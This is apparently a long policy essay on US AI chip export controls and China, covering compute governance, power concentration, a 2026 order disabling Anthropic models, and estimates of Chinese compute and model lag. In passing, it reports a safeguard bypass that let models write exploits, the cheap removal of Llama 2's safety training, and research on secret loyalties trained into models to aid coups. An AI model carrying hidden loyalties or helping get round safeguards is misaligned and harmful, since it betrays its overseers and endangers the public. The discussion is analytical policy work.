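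A finished model is much easier to move. V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on a single drive. Anyone with that file and the published design can run the model on a new chip without retraining it, once the model's operations work on that chip. In its release notes for V3, DeepSeek pointed users to a way of running it on Huawei's chips. CodeGeeX, a model that writes computer code, moved in the other direction. Its Chinese developers trained it on Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2022, before the controls, and released a version for Nvidia's chips. In a comment on Clare's post, aogara cited CodeGeeX as evidence that China was already building alternatives to Nvidia. Wei Dai replied that TSMC had made those Ascend chips.

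Published methods move between different makers' chips even more easily than models do, because they consist of mathematics and advice. Most safety research takes this form, including tests for dangerous abilities and ways to train a model to refuse harmful requests. A developer with only Huawei chips could adopt an American safety method after some extra engineering. However, a model's behaviour can depend slightly on the chips and software that run it. In September 2025 Anthropic traced part of a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to a fault in the compiler for Google's chips, so a developer that moves a model to different hardware should test it again.

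Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the best evidence that different hardware does not by itself lead to uncoordinated development. Each has its own compiler and kernels, and moving a project to them from CUDA takes the same kind of work as moving it to CANN. Yet Anthropic uses both as well as Nvidia's chips, and a safety method it develops on one can work on all three. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Congress could bind Google and its competitors that use Nvidia chips with a single law. American AI companies compete hard and may coordinate badly on safety, but observers don't attribute that to differences in their compilers.

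The Cipher Brief overstates the split when it describes China's AI sector as a parallel ecosystem "totally independent of Western influence". Even the hardware is not fully independent, since the same article says Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make about two million chiplets, the pieces of silicon from which its AI processors are assembled. A government can cut the remaining links between the two ecosystems far more thoroughly than incompatible software can. According to Trivium China, a research firm, China's commerce ministry has reportedly held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer Zhipu about export controls that could change how Chinese companies release their models' parameters. If Beijing restricted those releases, foreign researchers could no longer download the newest Chinese models to check them for dangerous behaviour.

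### Contact between people

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American policy has blocked an international system for AI safety, because no rules can work worldwide without China's government and companies. He adds that several leading Chinese AI organisations are on American blacklists, which makes it harder for them to attend international conferences.

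The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, published principles in 2019 that called for avoiding a "malicious AI race" and for continuous research on the risks of superintelligence. A commenter called ofer cited them under Clare's post to show that some people in China took these dangers seriously. In March 2025 BIS put the academy on its Entity List, so American suppliers now need a licence to send it goods or technology covered by the export regulations. The rules exempt published research, but a university lawyer who is unsure what the exemption covers may well advise against a joint project that the law would allow. Similarly, after BIS listed Huawei in 2019, American companies stayed away from some meetings on technical standards for fear of breaking the rules, and in 2020 BIS had to issue another rule to say that they could attend. The Entity List is separate from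 the performance limits on chips, so a government could keep the limits and still leave safety researchers off the list.

Contact matters most for information that nobody wants to publish. A developer that finds a new way round a model's safeguards, or learns that its model can help with a biological weapon, has good reason not to make that public, but it might tell other developers in private. American companies can do this through the Frontier Model Forum, which Triolo wants Chinese companies to join. Without such a channel, a Chinese developer could release a model with a weakness that American developers had found months earlier, or the reverse could happen. Regulators could also learn from each other. According to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, China makes developers of generative AI document where their training data came from and pass tests covering 31 listed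 risks. Chinese officials must by now know a good deal about which of those tests work.

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* answers a related complaint by Zilan Qian, who argued that Americans harm safety work with Chinese colleagues when they present export controls as a form of AI safety. The essay replies that the US government and the think tank RAND can work on controls while METR, which tests AI models, and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI build relationships. It concedes that the controls make building those relationships somewhat harder, and adds that Chinese developers have their own reasons not to lose control of an AI system.

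Triolo's own account partly supports the reply. In 2025, more than two years after the controls began, Chinese researchers met counterparts from OpenAI and Anthropic in Singapore to discuss priorities for safety research, so researchers had evidently stayed in touch. No leading Chinese AI company attended, but Triolo does not show that any would have come without the controls. The division of labour is less convincing for governments than for researchers, because Chinese officials would have to discuss safety with the same administration that restricts their chips.

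### Why a pause would be harder to trust

Triolo recalls Amodei himself warning in 2017 that a race between the United States and China "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". One way to avoid this would be for the two countries to agree to stop at some level of capability until researchers knew how to go further safely. China would be unlikely to accept a lower limit than the United States, but an equal limit would require the Americans to wait while China caught up or give up models they already had. The larger their lead, the more they would sacrifice, so if the controls add a year to that lead, an American president would have a larger sacrifice to defend at home.

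Supporters of the controls argue that China would negotiate only because the United States is ahead. A government that expects to lose a race has more to gain from stopping it, so they think the United States should give up its advantage only as part of a deal. This argument is sound but incomplete, because each side must also believe that the other will keep its word. In the game above, both sides raced because each doubted the other. The controls give China more reason to want an agreement, but they probably also make it trust American promises less. They might do less damage if Washington had said which Chinese safety commitments would end them, but the 2022 rules included no such offer.

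Triolo proposes relaxing the limits on chips for running models as a confidence-building measure. Beijing responded coolly when the United States reopened sales of the H20 and the H200, but this is only weak evidence against his idea, because the United States presented the sales as business and asked for nothing on safety in return.

### Two programmes and the risk of a shared mistake

Separate programmes might also have an advantage. Clare pointed out in 2022 that competition and varied policies can make civilisation more robust. Developers who use the same methods may all make the same mistake, and a shortage of chips can push some of them to try other methods. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's low costs to better use of memory and to synthetic (computer-generated) training data.

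How much it helps for programmes to use different methods depends on what a single failure would do. Suppose each of two programmes has a 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous system. If they rely on the same method, so that both fail or neither does, the chance of any failure is 2%. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail drops to 0.04%, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 3.96%. Independence therefore nearly doubles the risk when one escaped system is enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe, but it helps when the other programme can still contain or repair the damage.

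Variety can also expose a mistake before it does harm. If American developers wrongly believed that some training method made their systems honest, a Chinese team with a different approach might discover the error. For the discovery to help, the Chinese team would have to tell the Americans, and the Americans would have to believe it.

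## The case that controls concentrate power over AI

Some critics worry more that nobody will be able to rival the United States, or whoever controls its government, than that China will build a rival AI programme. A few firms control the supply of nearly all the best AI chips, and the US government claims authority over what most of those firms sell. Some researchers think this makes chips the best available tool for keeping AI safe, while others think it could lead to dictatorship. Both could be right, because a government could use the same power to cut off chips to reckless developers or to political opponents.

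### Why chips are easier to govern than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why a government that wants to regulate AI should start with chips. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy published data or a published algorithm for almost nothing, and no government can take it back. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and the paper lists four properties that make them easier to control.

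AI chips are detectable because a developer needs thousands of them in one place to train a large model. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the building that houses it is usually visible in satellite images. However, the images don't show what the chips are calculating, and an owner could hide the chips underground or inside a factory.

Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and multiply by their speed to estimate what their owner could train. A country's research talent is much harder to measure. Finally, their supply chain is concentrated, so a regulator has few companies to watch. AI chips for data centres made up only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so strict rules for them could leave ordinary computers unaffected.

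These properties could let a regulator find out who is training large models, steer chips towards some developers and away from others, and punish rule-breakers. The method works best against dangers from very large models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4, and a dangerous biological model might need no more than that. Researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, whose parameters were public, with one chip and $200. Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed limit on chips prevents less over time.

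This is not a defence of the export controls. Sastry and colleagues call cutting off access to compute a blunt instrument, because the controls sort buyers by country and company and largely ignore how those buyers intend to use the chips. The four properties would be as useful to an international regulator as to the US Department of Commerce.

### Chips in return for safety rules

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge, one of Sastry's co-authors, developed the idea into a treaty proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each member country would first require its own developers to assess the risks before a large training run, protect their models from theft, report their biggest data centres and let outsiders test the trained model. An international agency would then check the national regulators and use the results to decide which countries could buy leading chips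 in large numbers.

Belfield thinks refusing to sell chips would be an unusually strong penalty. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Stockpiling wouldn't protect a country for long, because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. Under Belfield's treaty, a country could start buying chips by adopting the safety rules. The present controls impose the same penalty but offer no way to avoid it, so a Chinese company can't qualify for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by testing its models more carefully.

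China would probably not be among the first to join the agency. Belfield expects mutual hostility, Chinese objections to the existing controls and Western fears of espionage to keep it out, leaving mostly American allies as members. The arrangement might make those allies regulate their developers better, but it would start without China, the main target of the controls.

He also admits that excluding a country encourages it to smuggle chips, find ways to train models with less compute and make its own chips. He replied in September 2024 that existing controls already create these incentives, that most assessments found little smuggling, and that Chinese self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". Huawei's reported use of shell companies to buy from TSMC suggests that he underestimated evasion. He also expects resentment like that caused by the nuclear treaty, which divides countries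 into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, import many advanced chips but had no regulation of the kind he wants.

### How control of chips could become control of people

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by thedavidsj, explains a weakness in the comparison with nuclear materials. Large quantities of uranium are mainly used to make bombs or electricity, so inspectors can track the uranium and ignore the millions of people who use the electricity. AI chips are themselves general-purpose, so an inspector who wants to stop only the dangerous uses has to know what the users are doing.

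The blogger thedavidsj, who played a leading part in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to identify dangerous computations while keeping others private, and concluded that probably none exists. If so, an authority that strictly controlled the world's compute could monitor everyone's work and also deny them compute, which they could hardly do without. thedavidsj fears that a government could use this power to make its rule permanent, perhaps with results worse than extinction, and thinks the danger is greater when democracies are already weakening.

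The essay by thedavidsj is about proposals to slow AI everywhere by controlling nearly all compute. It treats some export controls as justified, so its argument is about how far controls go. In 2022 the American controls mostly restricted sales to one country. They now also reach data centres in other countries, and companies that supply those data centres with chips have to consider who the tenants are. These rules are still far from monitoring every computation, but they move in the direction that worries thedavidsj.

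In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, describe how a few people might use AI to take over a country. Someone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and coups have often failed because too many of them refused. If AI systems could do this work, the person seizing power would no longer need their cooperation.

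The three researchers see three main dangers. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. An AI company, or someone inside it, could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to the models it helps to build. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The researchers recommend training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, having outsiders look for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest capabilities so that they can keep one another in check.

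Export controls have little effect on the risk of secret loyalties. They affect exclusive access more, but mainly between countries. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all still buy chips, so a faction that captured one of them would face American competitors with similar systems. But if the controls kept a foreign country's developers years behind, its government would have no similar systems to help it resist American domination. The controls also make it harder for the Chinese leadership to use AI to dominate its neighbours or its own citizens, which is a large part of why Amodei supports them. Whether the controls raise or lower the risk of a seizure of power therefore depends partly on which government one trusts less.

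Inside the United States, the controls could concentrate power if officials used licences to reward some companies and discipline others, or if the government gathered the chips into a single national project. Belfield compares a national project with private ones and with one run jointly by the United States, its allies and leading companies. He rates the national project the most secure against theft but the most open to misuse, including against democracy. The allied project comes first on five of his seven criteria and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, but they show that a project can be well protected from outsiders and still have very little to stop the people in charge from misusing it.

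One way to limit that danger is to divide the authority. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would start a very large training run only after several parties had approved it, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. But each party would then have a veto, and could use it to extract favours or block harmless work.

### The order that switched off Mythos and Fable

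In June 2026 the US government used its export powers on AI models themselves. On 12 June, just after Anthropic released its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use them, wherever that person was. The requirement applied to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company turned both models off for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice.

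The order had a safety reason. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. A user could then get a model to find unknown security holes in software and write code to exploit them.

The legal basis was much less clear. Commerce relied on both its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. That rule names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied it to everybody. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its parameters or code, as controlled technology. Its export bureau had also advised, in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using software remotely does not count as an export. The letter took a familiar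 form, but legal commentators at Just Security called its breadth unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the government had in effect withdrawn a technology worldwide through a secret letter.

The government relaxed the order after two weeks. From 26 June, certain "trusted partners", including major American companies and government agencies, could use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Users abroad got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. By then a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. On the same day as the second letter, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

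People who see concentration as a safeguard can point out that officials heard of a serious danger and quickly stopped it, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had published the models' parameters. But the same officials published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies, which supports the view that concentration is a danger. Both readings are fair. The interruption lasted only nineteen days, but the government could have made it much longer.

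An order of this kind hurts more when chips are restricted too. A country with plenty of chips could run an open-weight model in place of the one it lost, or eventually train its own. If it also needs American permission to buy chips, Washington can withhold both the model and the chips needed to replace it.

### What other countries did

Allies complained about the Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule gave 18 close partners easy access to chips and capped imports for most other countries. The first group left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, and the European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Since the Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply, nobody knows whether the caps would have driven the capped countries to other suppliers.

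The June order did take effect briefly. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft that has not been peer reviewed, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. They describe a rush to find alternatives and compare it with the history of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS.

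Galileo shows that even friendly countries will pay for independence, but it took many years and its designers had a fixed target, whereas a government trying to catch up in AI has to match models that keep improving. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times a year and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for such models. They consider it unrealistic for most states to train models at the leaders' pace. Most can, however, run someone else's model on computers in their own country.

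They need open-weight models for that, and several of the best are Chinese. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after the June order, and British and American government testers then compared its hacking ability with the best closed models'. Defenders need that ability too, to find weaknesses in their own networks. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through, Kimi K3 reached the end in one attempt out of ten. The strongest closed models did so six or seven times out of ten, though the testers had turned off safeguards that ordinary customers would face. A government that switched to Kimi K3 would get a useful but weaker model. The government would also depend on Beijing for the next version, although nobody could take away the copy it had already downloaded.

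Expressions of alarm are much easier to find than countries that have changed suppliers. Some earlier cases involving chips went in America's favour. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, said in late 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it a few months later. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei's chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day. Both countries had a strong reason to stay with American suppliers, since Nvidia's chips were better and Huawei had few to spare. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if Huawei could offer good chips in large numbers.

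### Why large buyers build their own

A rough calculation shows why China might respond so differently from Malaysia. Suppose losing access to foreign chips would cost a country L dollars a year, and its government puts the chance of this in any year at p. The expected loss is then p × L a year, so the government would pay up to that much each year for a domestic industry that removed the danger.

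| Country | Annual loss if cut off | Worth paying at a 2% risk | At a 20% risk | Once cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $200 billion | $4 billion | $40 billion | $200 billion |
| Small | $5 billion | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |

The amounts are hypothetical, but the difference between the rows is realistic. A chip industry costs billions of dollars a year whether the country that builds it is large or small. A small country may have no better choice than to stay dependent on foreign chips, even if US controls seriously alarm it, while a large one may decide that an industry it once considered too expensive is now worth the money. Exclusion therefore works best on the buyers that matter least to global risk, and it gives the buyer the controls were written for the strongest incentive to build its own industry.

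Sastry and colleagues raised this problem in 2024, writing that keeping AI chips from China gives it a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American involvement. Such a chain would be extremely hard to build, they wrote, but could eventually make any governance of AI through compute harder. They cite Paul Scharre, who worried that Washington had acted too early, and Gregory Allen, who pointed out that China was already working towards independence long before October 2022. In terms of the calculation, Allen is saying that Beijing already thought p was high.

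Predictable conditions might slow this process. Under Belfield's treaty, a government could lower its risk of being cut off by adopting the safety rules, so it would have less reason to build an expensive alternative. The June order had the opposite effect, because no ally could have avoided it by behaving well. But conditions would reassure China only if its leaders believed that Washington would keep selling chips to a rival that complied, even one about to overtake the United States. They have little reason to believe this, because American policy on the H20 and H200 changed direction twice in a year.

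If China does build enough good chips to export, small countries will gain a second supplier without paying for a chip industry of their own. That would weaken American power over them, as critics of concentration want. It would also weaken any safety rule that depends on withholding chips, since Beijing would decide what Huawei's customers had to promise to get chips.

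## How much the controls slow Chinese AI

All the arguments so far depend on how much the controls slow China, and people tend to mix up three measures of this. China has around a tenth of the world's AI compute, its best models trail American ones by about half a year, and its companies struggle to run their models for everyone who wants to use them at once. The controls may seem to have failed if you look only at the models, but to have worked very well if you look only at the chips.

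### China's share of the world's compute

The Chinese government reports 1,882 exaflops of AI compute (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) explains that this total counts simple, low-precision calculations. It would be between 120 and 230 exaflops by the stricter standard used to rank supercomputers. The official total equals the combined peak speed of about 950,000 H100 chips if officials counted 8-bit calculations, or 1.9 million if they counted 16-bit ones.

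To avoid this confusion, researchers count chips in H100-equivalents, meaning a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5, and an H20 as 0.15. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips Chinese companies get from all sources.

| Source of compute | Basis of the estimate | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
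|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | Sales data and company filings | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | Simulation from reported cases | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | Sales data and company reports | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Renting abroad | Simulation from known and suspected projects | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

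The total was about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold. The analyst set a plausible range for each unknown and ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn at random from those ranges. A single new case could change the results substantially. After prosecutors accused people at the American server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, the median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

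A colleague worked from demand instead, estimating how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and independently also got 2.8 million. In that second article, ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. An estimate from demand is sensitive to the share of time chips are assumed to be in use, because halving that share doubles the number of chips needed.

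*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of chips were smuggled into China, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and relies on a guess about how much smuggling was never discovered. If investigators and journalists caught 80% of it, the total would be about 375,000. If they caught 10%, it would be 3 million, before any allowance for false allegations or chips that never reached China. Epoch's middle guess was about 25%. The second method multiplies the number of vendors in China by the volume each might handle. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 respectively.

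Trade statistics give some independent support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The same page puts China's share of all AI compute since 2022 at about 10%, and the American share at 72%. These shares are based mainly on customs records and count chips by where they ended up, so China's share excludes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

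### How much Chinese companies rent

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent even Blackwell chips openly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s through a Japanese provider. Those chips have about as much computing power as 37,500 H100s.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports. According to the underlying figures in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, China's total compute would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million. The forecast predates the November rule, which is supposed to prevent most of the growth.

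Little is known about how much compute Chinese customers rent, because cloud companies do not publish those figures. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) estimates a lower limit of 670,000 H100-equivalents by adding up reported deals. Its upper limit, about 9 million, is all the compute available for commercial rent worldwide. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit.

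ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell from over a third in April to about a fifth in November, but its analysts had built a new model in between, so the drop does not mean that Chinese companies rented less. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that data centres in Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents from January to October.

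A simple share also understates how useful rented chips are. They tend to sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do, so in November ChinaTalk counted them as a third of the compute that China could use to train its most advanced models. For comparison, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American AI data centre. ChinaTalk's April article had taken nearly the opposite view of rented chips, supposing that distance would keep Chinese developers from using foreign data centres for large training runs. As a reader objected, distance probably doesn't matter much, because chips in training need fast connections to each other rather than to Beijing.

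### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. It measures China's lag as the time between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to match it, and finds an average lag of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The Institute for Progress puts the recent lag at about 6.5 months.

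Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is smaller. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, with a gap of 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks such as breaking into computer networks.

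The open-weight lag differs from China's lag because American and European companies also publish open-weight models, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. People often treat the two as the same because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. When the best open-weight model is Chinese, China's lag can be no longer than the open-weight lag, yet the published figures are 6.5 months for China and four months for open-weight models. These figures come from different analyses and cover different periods, and Epoch changed how it calculates the index in November 2026. A difference of two or three months between published lags therefore need not reflect any change in China.

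Some comparisons make the gap look much smaller. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports a gap of 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. The percentage means little on a chess-style rating scale such as Arena's, but a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Many users ask easy questions that both models answer well. On the simulated company network described earlier, by contrast, the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times as often as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

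All these lags are based on release dates, but a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is larger than the measured one.

Forecasts that China was about to catch up have not come true so far. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. It also argued that this would matter less than people feared, because the United States would still have far more compute for using AI across its economy.

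### Turning a compute deficit into time

Suppose the compute used for the leading models grows fivefold a year. A developer with a fifth of the leader's compute then has what the leader had a year ago. More generally, if compute grows g-fold a year, a developer with 1/D of the leader's compute is log D ÷ log g years behind. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's compute for training AI, according to ServerNews. At fivefold growth, that gap puts China almost 21 months behind in compute.

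The more slowly compute grows, the longer the delay a given compute deficit causes. The world's total AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If frontier compute grew only that fast, a fivefold deficit would mean a delay of 20 months.

Chinese models are not 20 months behind, partly because a developer that follows does not have to use the methods of 20 months ago. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose that these improvements make each chip worth a times as much every year, and that the follower learns of them at once. The lag is then log D ÷ log (g × a) years. With fivefold growth in compute, this gives:

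| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag with a fivefold deficit | Lag with a 16-fold deficit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 21 months |
| 3-fold | 7 months | 12 months |
| 10-fold | 5 months | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 3 months | 6 months |

According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage would give the United States a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers did not distil American models, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. The 13-month lead is close to the table's figure for a threefold yearly gain. But the table also gives a lead of about six months, close to the measured lag, without any distillation if the compute needed to catch up falls fast enough.

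How fast that happens is disputed. The title of a LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a very high estimate. Participants in the discussion argue that such figures overstate the savings, but that an estimate of threefold is too low. The measured lag cannot show how much of China's catching up comes from distillation and how much from better methods.

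The formula also treats each country as one developer, though both countries' compute is divided among several companies. A Chinese company with an unusually large share of its country's chips could come closer to the frontier than the national totals suggest, while one that had to share a small cluster would be further behind.

### How efficiency and distillation shorten the lag

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a developer with little compute can catch up in three ways. It can invent better methods, copy the methods of developers with more compute, or train on the outputs of those developers' models.

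DeepSeek did a good deal of inventing. Its V3 model uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each fragment of text, so training and running it take far less computation than its size would suggest. Copying methods saves even more computation, because a leading developer may try many designs before finding one that works, and a follower who knows which one worked can skip the failures. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, thinks that openness among Chinese developers helps in the same way, because most of them publish their models and others build on the results. By March 2026, people had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

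Distillation also saves compute. The developer sends a stronger model many questions, such as programming problems, and collects the answers and any reasoning that comes with them. It throws out the wrong answers and trains its own model to produce the rest. Without the stronger model, the developer's own model would have to attempt each problem many times to find a few good solutions, and every attempt takes compute.

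Distillation mostly helps in the later stages of training. A model first learns language and general knowledge from large amounts of text (pretraining), which takes a lot of compute. It then learns to solve problems and follow instructions (post-training). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that blocking distillation mainly slows smaller updates, which depend on post-training, while blocking remote access delays new flagship models, which need large pretraining runs (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*).

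It is unclear how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several of them, including Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI linked part of a similar effort to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot attributed the improvements in Kimi K3 to changes in the model's design and denied that they came from distillation. All three companies have a commercial interest in their claims, and outsiders cannot see the accounts involved or Moonshot's training data.

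### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency

Some critics argue that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to become efficient. Some evidence supports this. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, reads China's latest five-year plan as a response to the controls, because it pushes officials and companies to get more out of the computers they already have.

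But Chinese developers would have had reason to economise even without the controls. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. In testimony to Congress, Chan attributed the Chinese interest in efficiency to shortages of capital and compute and to Beijing's policy priorities. Companies with plenty of chips also look for savings, because a method that halves the cost of training lets them train a better model for the same money. DeepSeek's way of using only some of a model's parameters at a time refined an idea that Google researchers had published years before the controls.

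Some Chinese compute is still wasted despite the scarcity. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be sitting unused, many of them in data centres that state-owned companies ran badly. The essay suggests that the controls may have added to the waste by signalling to Chinese officials that AI chips were important, which led companies to buy them for political reasons, but it calls the evidence weak.

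The controls probably made some Chinese engineers try harder to save compute, but that does not mean China is better off. A developer with more chips would usually beat an equally efficient one with fewer, and once DeepSeek publishes a method, American developers can use it on much larger clusters.

### Which chips trained the Chinese models

If China's best models relied entirely on Chinese chips, the small lag would mean that China could keep up without American hardware. According to one widely repeated claim, Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan similarly claims to have trained LongCat-2.0, a model with a trillion parameters, on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

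A report published on 12 November 2026 gives contrary evidence. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small group called Unemployment Labs, examined the published parameters of Chinese models for traces of the hardware used. He concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six models released since April.

DePue's method depends on how training begins. Software first fills the model with random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. The chip's processing units share this work, so the number of units determines where each value lands. In Kasanmascheff's simplified example, from *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, one worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97 if 48 workers share the job, but positions 1, 41 and 81 if 40 do. Training later changes most of the numbers but leaves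 a few almost untouched, such as those for symbols that never occur in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for those that reproduced the surviving numbers.

DePue then checked some of the matches on real chips. A Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, and an H100 reproduced the surviving values of the older V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's numbers. For the remaining five models, a specially configured AMD chip could in principle have left the same traces, but he thinks this very unlikely.

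Such a match is hard to explain as chance, but it identifies only the chips that produced the starting values. A developer could in principle start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes DePue's group as acknowledging that the traces "do not establish where the chips were located" or whether anyone broke the rules. The US government barred the sale of Blackwell chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in Malaysia. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked his results, but he did not name them. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November.

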